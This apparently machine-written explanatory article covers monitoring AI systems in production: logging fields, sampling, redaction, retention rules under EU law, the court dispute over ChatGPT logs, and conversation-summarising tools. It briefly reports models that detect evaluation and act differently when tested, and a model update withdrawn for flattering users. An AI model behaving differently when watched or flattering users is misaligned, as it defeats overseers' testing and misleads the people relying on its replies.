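# Monitoring AI systems in production: logging under privacy limits and evaluating model updates

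## What is monitored when an AI system is in use

Monitoring an AI system in production means measuring how it behaves after release, while people and other programs are using it. The system is usually a large language model, which generates text, plus the ordinary software around it, as in chatbots, coding assistants and customer-support agents. Its *production traffic* is the stream of requests from users and programs, together with the replies. Operators store some of that traffic in *logs*, which are records of a request, its reply and the circumstances in which the system handled it. They use the logs to try to work out whether the system still does its job and whether the next version will do it better.

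Software companies monitored their services this way long before language models existed. Language models are harder to monitor because the same input can produce different outputs, and because much of their behavior comes from training without anyone having specified it.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support agent about a disputed refund, the example *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses to explain why such systems vary. The customer's message is a small part of what the model receives. The shop's software puts a *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, before the message. It also adds the conversation so far, a list of tools the model may call, and documents it has looked up, here the refund policy and the customer's account history.

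Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives a first-hand account of the same assembly in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives five things before the user's first message: a system message controlled by OpenAI's server, the tool definitions, instructions specific to the model, a description of what the agent may do to the user's files, and a note of the current folder. A user who types one line about adding a diagram also sends all of this, mostly without seeing it.

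The model then uses its *weights*, the numbers set during training, to compute a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text. A decoder picks one token according to the operator's sampling settings and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats. The serving hardware handles many people's requests together. The output may be a reply or a tool call, such as a request to look up an order. For a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Filters and validation rules can block an output, force a retry or send the case to a human. A *trace* is the set of linked log records for the whole task, including each model call and tool call.

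A change at any of these points can change what the customer sees, even if the model's name stays the same. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes three such changes to its coding product Claude Code in spring 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, shipped a caching bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Users complained that Claude had become less intelligent and more forgetful. The API, through which customers' own programs reach the same models, had none of these problems.

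The model's weights can also change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may put a new version behind an unchanged name, and OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" field to help customers track such changes. Tools and documents change without any decision by the operator, such as when an order database gains rows or a web page disappears. People who monitor AI systems therefore need to define *update* broadly, as any change that can alter replies, whether to the weights, the system prompt, the settings or the serving software.

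### Why the same prompt gives different replies

Even when nobody has changed anything, two identical requests can get different replies. Much of this variation is deliberate. The decoder usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to probabilities computed from the scores, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top token. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

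$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example with four candidate tokens, the most likely token has a probability of 0.64 at a temperature of 1. That probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.45 at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0, the formula for these probabilities would divide by zero, so software normally picks the highest-scoring token every time.

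Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt, both in production and in offline tests, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

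The cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and a different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digits is enough to swap them, and the rest of the reply then continues from different text. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 replies then matched. The modified software was slower, however, and in a separate test it took 42 seconds at best for a job that the standard version finished in 26.

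Feynman's birthplace is a harmless case, but others are more serious. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of a small reasoning model varied by up to 9% when only the number of chips, their type and the batch size differed. In an agent, a difference of a few tokens can turn a call that looks up an order into one that escalates the case. If an engineer resends a user's prompt and gets a good reply, the user's complaint may therefore still be valid.

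### Learned habits, instructions and software faults

When a strange behaviour recurs, the operator has to find its cause, because the remedy depends on it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. If that account is right, correcting the prompt should end the behaviour.

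A few months later, some Claude users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to misconfigured serving software, which gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Anthropic fixed the problem by rolling back the change, without retraining the model.

A *learned behaviour* is a tendency that a model acquires in training, and it survives both of those remedies. The best-documented small example is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI investigated a further rise a few months later and found the word concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which adds a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy replies were 2.5% of all replies but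 contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per reply about 78 times that of other replies.

A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favoured creature words, and the habit spread to responses written without the Nerdy prompt, although those figures alone would point to the prompt as the cause. When OpenAI followed samples through training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with the prompt and without it. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex to suppress such mentions.

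An instruction can hide a learned habit without removing it, so a low count of the behaviour in production logs is weak evidence about what the model has learned. OpenAI could settle the question because it had its own training records. A company that rents a model can do much less, but it can remove the suspect instruction and check whether the behaviour persists.

### Tests before release and measurement in use

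Tests before release run a model on chosen inputs under controlled conditions. They allow a fair comparison of two versions on the same tasks, and they let testers try dangerous requests without putting users at risk. They cannot reproduce everything people will ask or do with the answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assigns the study of real use to measurement after release. This measurement is meant to confirm that a system works in real conditions, track unforeseen outputs, and catch unexpected consequences when the system enters a new setting. The paper also mentions models that detect when they are being evaluated, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use.

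A fault can get past testing. The new line that set a length limit in Claude Code went through several weeks of internal testing with no sign of harm. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after users complained, and one of them showed a 3% drop. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery had also passed its checks before release.

A weakness specific to production is that nobody supplies the correct answers. An operator can see what the system replied but often has no easy way to tell whether the reply was correct. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference data among the barriers to monitoring.

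### Rates, samples and intervals

Since a single reply proves little, the basic quantity in monitoring is the *behaviour rate*, the share of replies that show a given behaviour, usually stated per 100,000 replies. Operators seldom check every reply, and instead estimate the rate from a sample.

In the Feynman test, 8 replies in 1,000 were hits, a rate of 0.8%. Another 1,000 runs might easily have given 5 or 12. A *confidence interval* puts a range on this uncertainty: over many repeated samples, a 95% interval will contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 8 in 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.6% (by Wilson's method, which works well for small counts), so the true rate could plausibly be half the estimate or twice it. In a hypothetical sample of 100,000 replies with 800 hits, the estimate is the same but the interval runs only from 0.75% to 0.86%, so 100 times as much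 data makes the estimate roughly ten times as precise.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the replies are independent and that the sample resembles the traffic of interest. The first assumption is doubtful here, because identical requests in the same batch tend to be rounded the same way, and the eight odd replies may have come from only a few batches. If they did, the real uncertainty is wider than the interval. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that people who monitor AI systems ignore uncertainty altogether.

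### NIST's six categories

NIST published the report by Rao and colleagues in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops included 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting of the NIST AI Consortium. NIST staff sorted the material into six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question.

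| Category | Question | A difficulty that the report records |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting drift, a change over time in inputs or behaviour |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Fragmented logs across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Little research on how users and systems influence each other |
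| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | A complicated and changing set of policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Defining measures of benefit to people |

Logging, measuring behaviour and testing updates belong mainly to the functionality, operational and human-factors categories. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are loose. For example, a model that starts flattering its users after an update has both a functionality problem and a human-factors problem.

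NIST found overall that validated methods, best practices and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Workshop attendees said it was often unclear what to measure and what to do once an anomaly appeared. Their comments are evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but NIST did not test any monitoring method. Its literature search stopped in June 2025, so some of the gaps may have narrowed since. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the reverse was true of security. This may mean that research on the everyday quality of these systems lags behind the need for it.

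### The most useful records are the most private

Privacy is also on NIST's list of barriers, and it limits nearly everything an operator might do about the others. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that an agent's logs include the full context the model received, its output, every tool call and result, retries, filter decisions and changes of state. In the refund case, that means the customer's complaint, the order and the account history. Without these, the log may show when something went wrong but not why. Removing names only partly protects users, because an outsider can still identify them in some cases from timestamps and details of their activity, a risk that Rao and colleagues take from earlier work on AI agents.

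Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. During the company's serving faults of August and September 2025, these controls protected users' privacy but also kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Sometimes no record exists. OpenAI, for example, offers customers an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, and Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation with every request partly so that OpenAI's servers don't have to store it. In other cases, what an operator may keep and who may read it depend on privacy rules and the operator's promises to customers.

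Engineers can more easily read conversations that users share by pressing a feedback button or filing a report. Such reports helped Anthropic find its faults in both 2025 and 2026, but they are a poor sample. One workshop attendee told NIST that users tend to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. Complaints can lead engineers to a bug, but engineers cannot use them to work out how often a behaviour occurs, because nobody knows how many similar conversations went unreported.

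## Deciding what to log, how long to keep it and who may read it

Complaints are a poor sample, so an operator who wants to know how a system usually behaves has to log some ordinary traffic and decide in advance what to record. If nobody recorded which system prompt produced a reply in August, an engineer can't find out in November. But every extra field is something a thief can steal or a court can demand.

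A log contains metadata and content, which call for different treatment. The *metadata* describe the exchange, such as when it happened, which model answered and how long the reply was. The *content* is the text itself. Metadata take little storage space, are usually less private, and are enough to locate many faults. Checking the agent's behaviour, such as whether it flatters customers or invents a refund policy, nearly always requires the content at some stage.

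### One log record, field by field

The table below shows one model call from the refund case, with invented values. The last column shows how OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treat each field. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and the conventions set common names so that one company's tools can read another's logs. A *span* records one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, and linked spans make up a trace. "Opt-in" means the field is recorded only if the operator switches it on.

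| Field | Invented value | What an engineer can't tell without it | In the conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 Nov 2026, 14:02:07 UTC; took 2.1 s | Whether a fault began with a release | Part of every span |
| Pseudonymous account | u_7f3a | Whether 500 bad replies went to 500 people or to one | No field for a model call |
| Conversation | c_1902 | What happened earlier in the same exchange | Required when available |
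| Model requested; model that answered | support-large; support-large-0917 | Whether the provider changed the model behind a name | Required if available; recommended |
| System prompt version | refund-42 | Whether new wording changed the replies | No field for a version; full text opt-in |
| Settings | temperature 0.7; limit 800 tokens | Whether sampling or a length limit explains an odd reply | Recommended |
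| Server pool | eu-b | Whether only some machines are faulty | Server address only |
| Token counts and stop reason | 6,210 in, 5,900 of them cached; 143 out; "stop" | Whether the prompt shrank or the reply hit its limit | Recommended |
| Tool calls | look_up_order; 0.4 s; no error | Whether the model had the right facts | Name recommended; arguments and results opt-in |
| Filter result | passed | Whether the model or a filter refused | No field for a model call |
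| User feedback | thumbs down | Which replies users disliked | No field for a model call |
| Text | stored separately, reference 88c1 | What the customer asked and what the agent replied | Opt-in |

The record has two fields for the model because a provider can point an old name at a new version. An operator who logs only the requested name will see replies change for no apparent reason. For the system prompt, a version number works as long as everyone remembers to update it. A *hash*, a short code computed from the full text, is safer because it changes when anyone edits even a single character. If each Claude Code record had included a hash, the first request with the new line about reply length would have stood out.

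Token counts are useful for detecting faults as well as for billing. A bug that discards part of the conversation, as the caching bug in Claude Code did, might first appear as a fall in input tokens per turn.

Deciding what to log is harder for tool calls because the useful part is private. Suppose the agent tells a customer that her order doesn't exist. It may have looked up the wrong number, the database may have returned nothing, or the model may have misread a correct answer. An engineer can't tell which happened from the tool's name and running time. The engineer needs the arguments and the result, which contain details of the customer's order.

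The fields are most useful in combination. If the bad replies all come from pool eu-b, the first thing to check is the serving software. If they come from every pool but only with prompt refund-42, the first thing to check is the prompt. A company that rents its model usually can't compare the provider's pools, because it sees only the address it sends requests to.

### What the standard records by default

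The conventions still have the status "Development", so the names may change. They require only two fields in every case, the type of operation and the provider. Their table for a model call doesn't include the account, the prompt version, the filter result or the user's feedback, so an operator who wants those has to add them. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, describes a standard event for evaluator results, which can hold a grader's labels.

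OpenTelemetry's conventions leave message text unrecorded by default because of storage cost, regulation and the need to control access to user data separately from operational data. An operator who wants the text can record it in two ways. The first is to put the messages directly on the span, where anyone who can read the trace can read them. The conventions describe this as suitable mainly before production, or where the storage already meets privacy rules. The second is to put the text in a separate store and leave only a reference on the span. The conventions recommend this for production systems with sensitive data, because the operator can then let, for example, fifty engineers see the metadata but only three see the text.

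Many operators keep only a sample of their traces to save money. In the second pattern, however, the hook (the small program that uploads the text) is supposed to run whether or not the sampler keeps the span, and regardless of the settings that turn on message recording. A team that believes it keeps 1% of its traffic could therefore be storing the text of all of it, unless someone also wrote the sampling rule into the hook.

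Private text can still get into the logs when the message fields are left off. It often gets in through free-text error messages, such as when a database rejects an email address and includes it in the error, or through custom fields that a developer added during an investigation and forgot to remove.

### How much of the text to keep

An operator has roughly five choices for the content.

| Choice | What it protects | What becomes invisible |
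|---|---|---|
| Store all of it | Very little; users depend entirely on later safeguards | Almost nothing until the text expires |
| Store a random sample | Every conversation outside the sample | Most rare events, and the text behind most complaints |
| Store only grader labels | The wording of every exchange | The grader's mistakes, and any behaviour nobody had defined |
| Store only what users report | Conversations that nobody reports | Faults that users don't notice or don't mind, and how common any fault is |
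| Store nothing | All of the text, including from later court demands | Everything except metadata |

Logging only a sample of replies is an easy compromise for common behaviours, but it works poorly for rare ones. Suppose a service sends a million replies a day, and 2 in every 100,000 promise a refund the shop doesn't allow. That makes 20 bad replies a day. A 1% sample would contain 0.2 of them on average, so the chance of catching at least one on a given day is about 18%. Over a month the sample would contain about six, enough to prove that the problem exists but too few to measure it well.

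If an operator samples individual requests, most long conversations that reach the log will be fragments. When each request is kept independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of keeping both of any two given turns in a conversation is 1 in 10,000. The usual remedy is to sample whole conversations, for instance by hashing each conversation's identifier and keeping the conversation if the result falls in the lowest hundredth of the range.

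Samplers often select which requests to log when they start, before any reply exists. The conventions specify five fields that should be available at that point, including the model and the server address, but none of them can show whether the reply will be bad. An operator who wants to keep a larger share of errors and blocked replies therefore has to select them afterwards. The operator must also record the probability with which each conversation was kept, because unbiased rates can't be calculated from the sample without it.

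Storing only labels protects users better than storing the text. A grader processes each reply in memory and records a label such as "promised a refund: yes", and the text is then discarded. But if someone later discovers that the grader labelled "I'll ask about a refund" as a promise, they can't run a better grader on the same replies. They also can't count a behaviour that nobody had thought to label. For example, OpenAI couldn't have traced the spread of "goblin" from labels alone unless someone had already created a label for goblins.

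An operator that keeps only user reports could take a long time to notice that its model flatters users, since few people complain about a reply that agrees with them too much.

A service like the shop's could sensibly start by keeping metadata and labels for everything, the text of a small sample of whole conversations for a few weeks, and reported conversations until someone has resolved them. The sample lets people check the grader. Tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which summarise groups of conversations, can show which topics come up without anyone reading the originals. None of this covers use outside the logged system. One attendee told Rao and colleagues that organisations don't know which AI services their staff use on personal devices.

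### Purpose, consent and redaction

Protecting users' privacy starts with writing down the purpose of logging before storing anything. With a specific purpose, such as "to find and fix wrong replies about refunds", an engineer can work out what to collect and when to stop, whereas "to improve our services" permits nearly anything. Training a model on the conversations is a separate purpose from monitoring, and users may reasonably accept one and refuse the other. An operator that relies on consent has to record who consented to what and honour withdrawals. A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people who appear in the logs, since users paste in emails from colleagues and describe the illnesses of relatives.

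The next step is *redaction*, which means removing identifying details from the text, preferably before it reaches permanent storage. Pattern-matching works well on card numbers and email addresses, which have a fixed form. Names and street addresses need a trained model, because names like "Rose" and "Reading" are also ordinary words. A good redactor replaces each name with the same label throughout the conversation, such as PERSON_1, so that a reader can still tell who is who.

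How good does it have to be? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company stores one million prompts, that 5% of them contain an identifier, and that its redactor finds 95% of those:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.95) = 2{,}500$$

A redactor that finds 95% of identifiers leaves a name, number or address in 2,500 of the 50,000 sensitive prompts, assuming one identifier per prompt. If each prompt contains three, and the redactor has the same 95% chance of finding each one independently, it removes all three from only about 86% of prompts and leaves at least one in roughly 7,100. Even with one identifier per prompt, it would have to find more than 99.8% of them to leave fewer than 100 prompts exposed.

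A company can find a larger share of personal data by setting the redactor to flag text more readily, but the redactor will then also remove more harmless text. If it wrongly blanks out something in 1% of the 950,000 harmless prompts, it damages 9,500 of them, perhaps by deleting the name of the product a user is complaining about. A vendor's accuracy figure is of little use without both the share of personal data found and the share of harmless prompts damaged, measured on the operator's own traffic. A redactor tuned on English business email may do much worse on Turkish slang or a pasted spreadsheet.

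### Details that still identify someone

Even if a redactor removed every name and number, the remaining facts could still identify someone. Suppose a stored prompt reads, "I'm a vet in [TOWN], we had twins in March, and the parcel went to the clinic." The shop's delivery region has, say, 80,000 adults and 40 vets. Perhaps two of those vets had a baby this year, and it is unlikely that both had twins. A neighbour would recognise the vet at once, and a stranger could probably identify them through social media.

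In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days New York Times reporters had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname. Few of her searches would have identified her on their own, but the number showed that they all came from the same user.

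Prompts are longer than searches and often more personal, and their timestamps add to the risk of identifying users. Rounding times to the nearest hour and dropping rare details reduces this risk but also makes faults harder to find, a problem for which Rao and colleagues repeat the term "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The operator therefore still needs to control who can access the data.

### Pseudonyms, keys and access

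A *pseudonym* is a stable code that stands for an account, like u_7f3a in the example record. A plain hash of the customer's email address or phone number is not a safe pseudonym, because an attacker can hash every possible ten-digit phone number in seconds on one good graphics card and look for matches. A *keyed* hash mixes a secret number, the key, into the calculation, so that nobody without the key can repeat it. The team that reads the logs shouldn't hold the key.

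Changing the key every month gives each user a new pseudonym and stops anyone from assembling a year of one person's conversations. It also stops the operator from noticing that the same customer has had the same fault for months. A service for anonymous recipe questions can easily do without that information, but a service that advises patients may need it.

Encryption scrambles stored text so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects against a stolen disk or a leaked backup, but not against an employee whose software decrypts the text as part of the job. To control what employees read, the operator needs *access approval*. An engineer states which conversations she needs and why, a second person agrees, the permission expires after a few hours, and the system logs what she opened. Somebody then has to read the access log, which organisations tend to forget. Strict controls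 slow engineers down, and during Anthropic's 2025 faults they kept engineers from seeing the faulty replies.

Sharing logs across companies is even harder. Rao and colleagues quote earlier work warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may block sharing even where the law allows it. If a shop's agent fails because of a change at the model provider, the shop and the provider may each hold part of the evidence and have no right to show it to the other.

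### Retention, deletion and zero retention

A *retention period* is the time after which the operator erases a record. Different parts of the record should have different periods. The operator might keep the text for 30 days and the metadata for a year, and can keep daily totals such as "412 refusals" indefinitely if they are large enough not to identify anyone. The period limits what the operator can investigate later. Detecting faults that appear slowly requires old records for comparison. With a 30-day limit, nobody can check in March whether a strange phrase was already common in November, unless somebody saved a count.

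Deleting a conversation is difficult because copies of it may exist in a backup, a set of examples for testing graders and a spreadsheet on somebody's laptop. Each copy needs the conversation's identifier so that the company can find it when someone requests deletion. Backups are hard to edit, so some companies encrypt each account's text with its own key and destroy the key when the user leaves, which makes the text unreadable. If the company has already trained a model on the conversation, deleting the log doesn't change the model's weights.

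Under a *zero-retention* contract, like OpenAI's Zero Data Retention, the provider processes a request and keeps neither the prompt nor the reply. This is strong protection against leaks at the provider. The customer may keep its own logs, and must do so if it wants to investigate anything, because the provider will have no copy. Some features, such as file storage, require the provider to keep data, so the customer needs to check which features the contract covers. Because the provider has no record of zero-retention traffic, any overall rate it estimates from the rest is biased.

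Providers' promises about retention and training depend on the product as much as on the company. When Anthropic revised its consumer terms in August 2025, it asked people on its personal plans to choose whether it could train on their chats, and set retention at five years for those who agreed and 30 days for those who refused. The change didn't apply to its business plans or API. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to keep ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them and then erase them within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. It trained on personal users' chats unless they opted out. It didn't train on API traffic by default, and it kept the logs it used to detect API abuse for up to 30 days.

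Under its 2025 terms, Google's Gemini app deleted activity after 18 months unless the user chose another period. But if human reviewers had examined a chat, Google unlinked it from the account and kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original. Companies revise such terms often, so a buyer should keep a dated copy of its own contract's terms. It should read the exceptions first, because they apply to the conversations that a monitoring team is most likely to look at.

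### Duties to keep logs in the EU

The law can also require organisations to keep more records. The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and AI in some of the regulated products listed in Annex I. A refund agent would normally fall into neither group. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

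Under *Article 12* in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article prescribes no general list of fields and doesn't mention prompts or replies. It sets a minimum only for certain biometric systems, which must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result.

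*Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, as reproduced on the site RGPD, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers and also requires them to monitor the system. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs that are under their own control. A hospital that uses a high-risk system through a zero-retention contract would therefore have to plan to keep the logs itself.

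The European Commission's text of *Article 72* also requires *post-market monitoring*. Providers have to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data, partly from deployers, on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. Storing logs without analysing them wouldn't satisfy this requirement.

None of these duties binds in practice yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It did not change the start date of Article 72, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start on the later dates. The Commission must give providers guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

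A high-risk system already on the market before its deadline falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider who replaces the underlying model in 2028 could therefore bring an old product under the logging duties, and would do well to determine before the release whether the new model counts as a significant change in design.

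The same amendment allows the Commission's AI Office to order a company to keep all data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, even if the company's retention schedule would have it deleted. With some exceptions, this power covers systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and systems that form part of very large online platforms.

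### Duties to delete them

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, however, an organisation may process only personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the stated purpose, a principle called *data minimisation*. It may not keep them in identifiable form for longer than that purpose needs. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. These rules apply to pseudonymised records too, because a record labelled u_7f3a is still personal data if the operator holds the key that links it to a customer.

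The two laws conflict less than they appear to. Articles 19 and 26 both set a six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise", in particular by data protection law. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse erasure where EU or national law obliges it to keep the data, or where it needs the data for legal claims. Article 12 requires logs of events, not whole conversations, so a reasonable design keeps a minimal event record for six months or longer and erases the text much sooner. If a risk can only be recognised from the text, as with a system that advises on benefits, that design may keep too little, and the operator should write down why it keeps more.

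The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them as of August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so the existing text applies.

### When a court overrides a deletion promise

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. The Times and other news publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT's replies reproduced their work, but OpenAI was deleting some of the logs they could have used to find out. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased and data that privacy laws might have required it to erase.

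For over four months, pressing "delete" in ChatGPT removed a conversation from the user's view but not from OpenAI's storage. Customers with Zero Data Retention were not affected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve, and OpenAI said that its Enterprise and Edu customers were not affected either. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it continued to hold the data it had already preserved.

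The next dispute was over who could see the logs. Lee (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the news publishers first asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected this proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

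OpenAI argued that chats without news content were irrelevant. Wang found them relevant to the company's own defence of *fair use*, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, because they could show whether ChatGPT's replies compete with the originals in general. The court called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI's removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts what the lawyers may do with the material. It also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the police tap.

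Removing identifying details provides only limited privacy protection on its own. At the invented rates in the earlier example, a redactor would leave an identifier in 50,000 of 20 million chats, so privacy also depends heavily on the protective order.

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI as deception alleged* that they accuse the company of destroying millions of chat histories and of hiding for two years that it could search its data for their articles. They rely on an OpenAI expert's April testimony, but the public version of the filing blacks out what he admitted. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" and the motion another attempt to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case.

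One of the publishers' accusations is that about 19 billion automatic redactions, or some 950 per chat, left the 20 million chats nearly unusable, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI denies the publishers' claims, and nobody outside the case can check the figure. If it is roughly right, the sample had the opposite fault from the 2,500 exposed prompts, because so much was removed that the court could no longer use the remaining text to answer the question it wanted the sample for.

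In its reply, filed on 14 August, OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search, and urged the judge to reject sanctions that could bar it from using the 20 million chats in its own defence (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 2 November 2026, both sides were still waiting for the judge to decide the main question, whether OpenAI's copying was fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

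## Summarising conversations without people reading them

The publishers in the OpenAI case wanted the chats themselves, but an operator can often learn what people ask of its system, and where it fails them, without having staff read conversations. A language model reads them instead, and staff see only descriptions of large groups of conversations. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives the tool's design, prompts and test results.

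### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose the vet with the twins, whose parcel went to the clinic, asks Claude to help her write a complaint letter because the shop refuses a refund. The conversation and outputs below are invented, but the steps are the ones Clio uses.

Clio first extracts *facets*, which are attributes of the conversation. Ordinary code counts the turns, and a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) answers questions such as what the user asked for. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For the vet, it might write, "The user asked for help drafting a complaint to a retailer about a misdelivered order."

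A second model turns that sentence into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Each embedding is a point in space, and an algorithm called *k-means* sorts the points into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The vet's request ends up near other people's complaints about parcels. For a large dataset, *k* can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps its exact values of *k* secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

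A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names and describes each cluster. Its prompt contains 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the description captures what sets the cluster apart. The vet's cluster might be called "Write complaints to retailers about deliveries". Claude then groups the clusters into broader ones, such as "Draft consumer correspondence", and groups those into still broader ones. An analyst can browse this hierarchy as a tree or a map and colour it by another facet, such as language.

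Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. The first step accounts for $45 of that because it is the only one in which a model reads every conversation. The total therefore rises almost in proportion to conversation length, and a long session with a coding agent would cost far more than a chat.

### Four layers of protection

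The instruction to omit private details from each summary is the first of Clio's four privacy layers. Second, Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so one person with 500 chats about an unusual illness can't form a cluster alone. Third, Clio instructs the larger model to keep private details out of the cluster descriptions. Fourth, an auditing model scores each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score too low.

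To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditing model at several stages on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. This is encouraging but limited evidence. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as the cost estimate assumes, the test covered only about 50 descriptions, and finding no private information in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%. The auditing model had scored 98% on a separate test of 1,237 examples, but the failing examples in that test were clean descriptions with fictional private details inserted.

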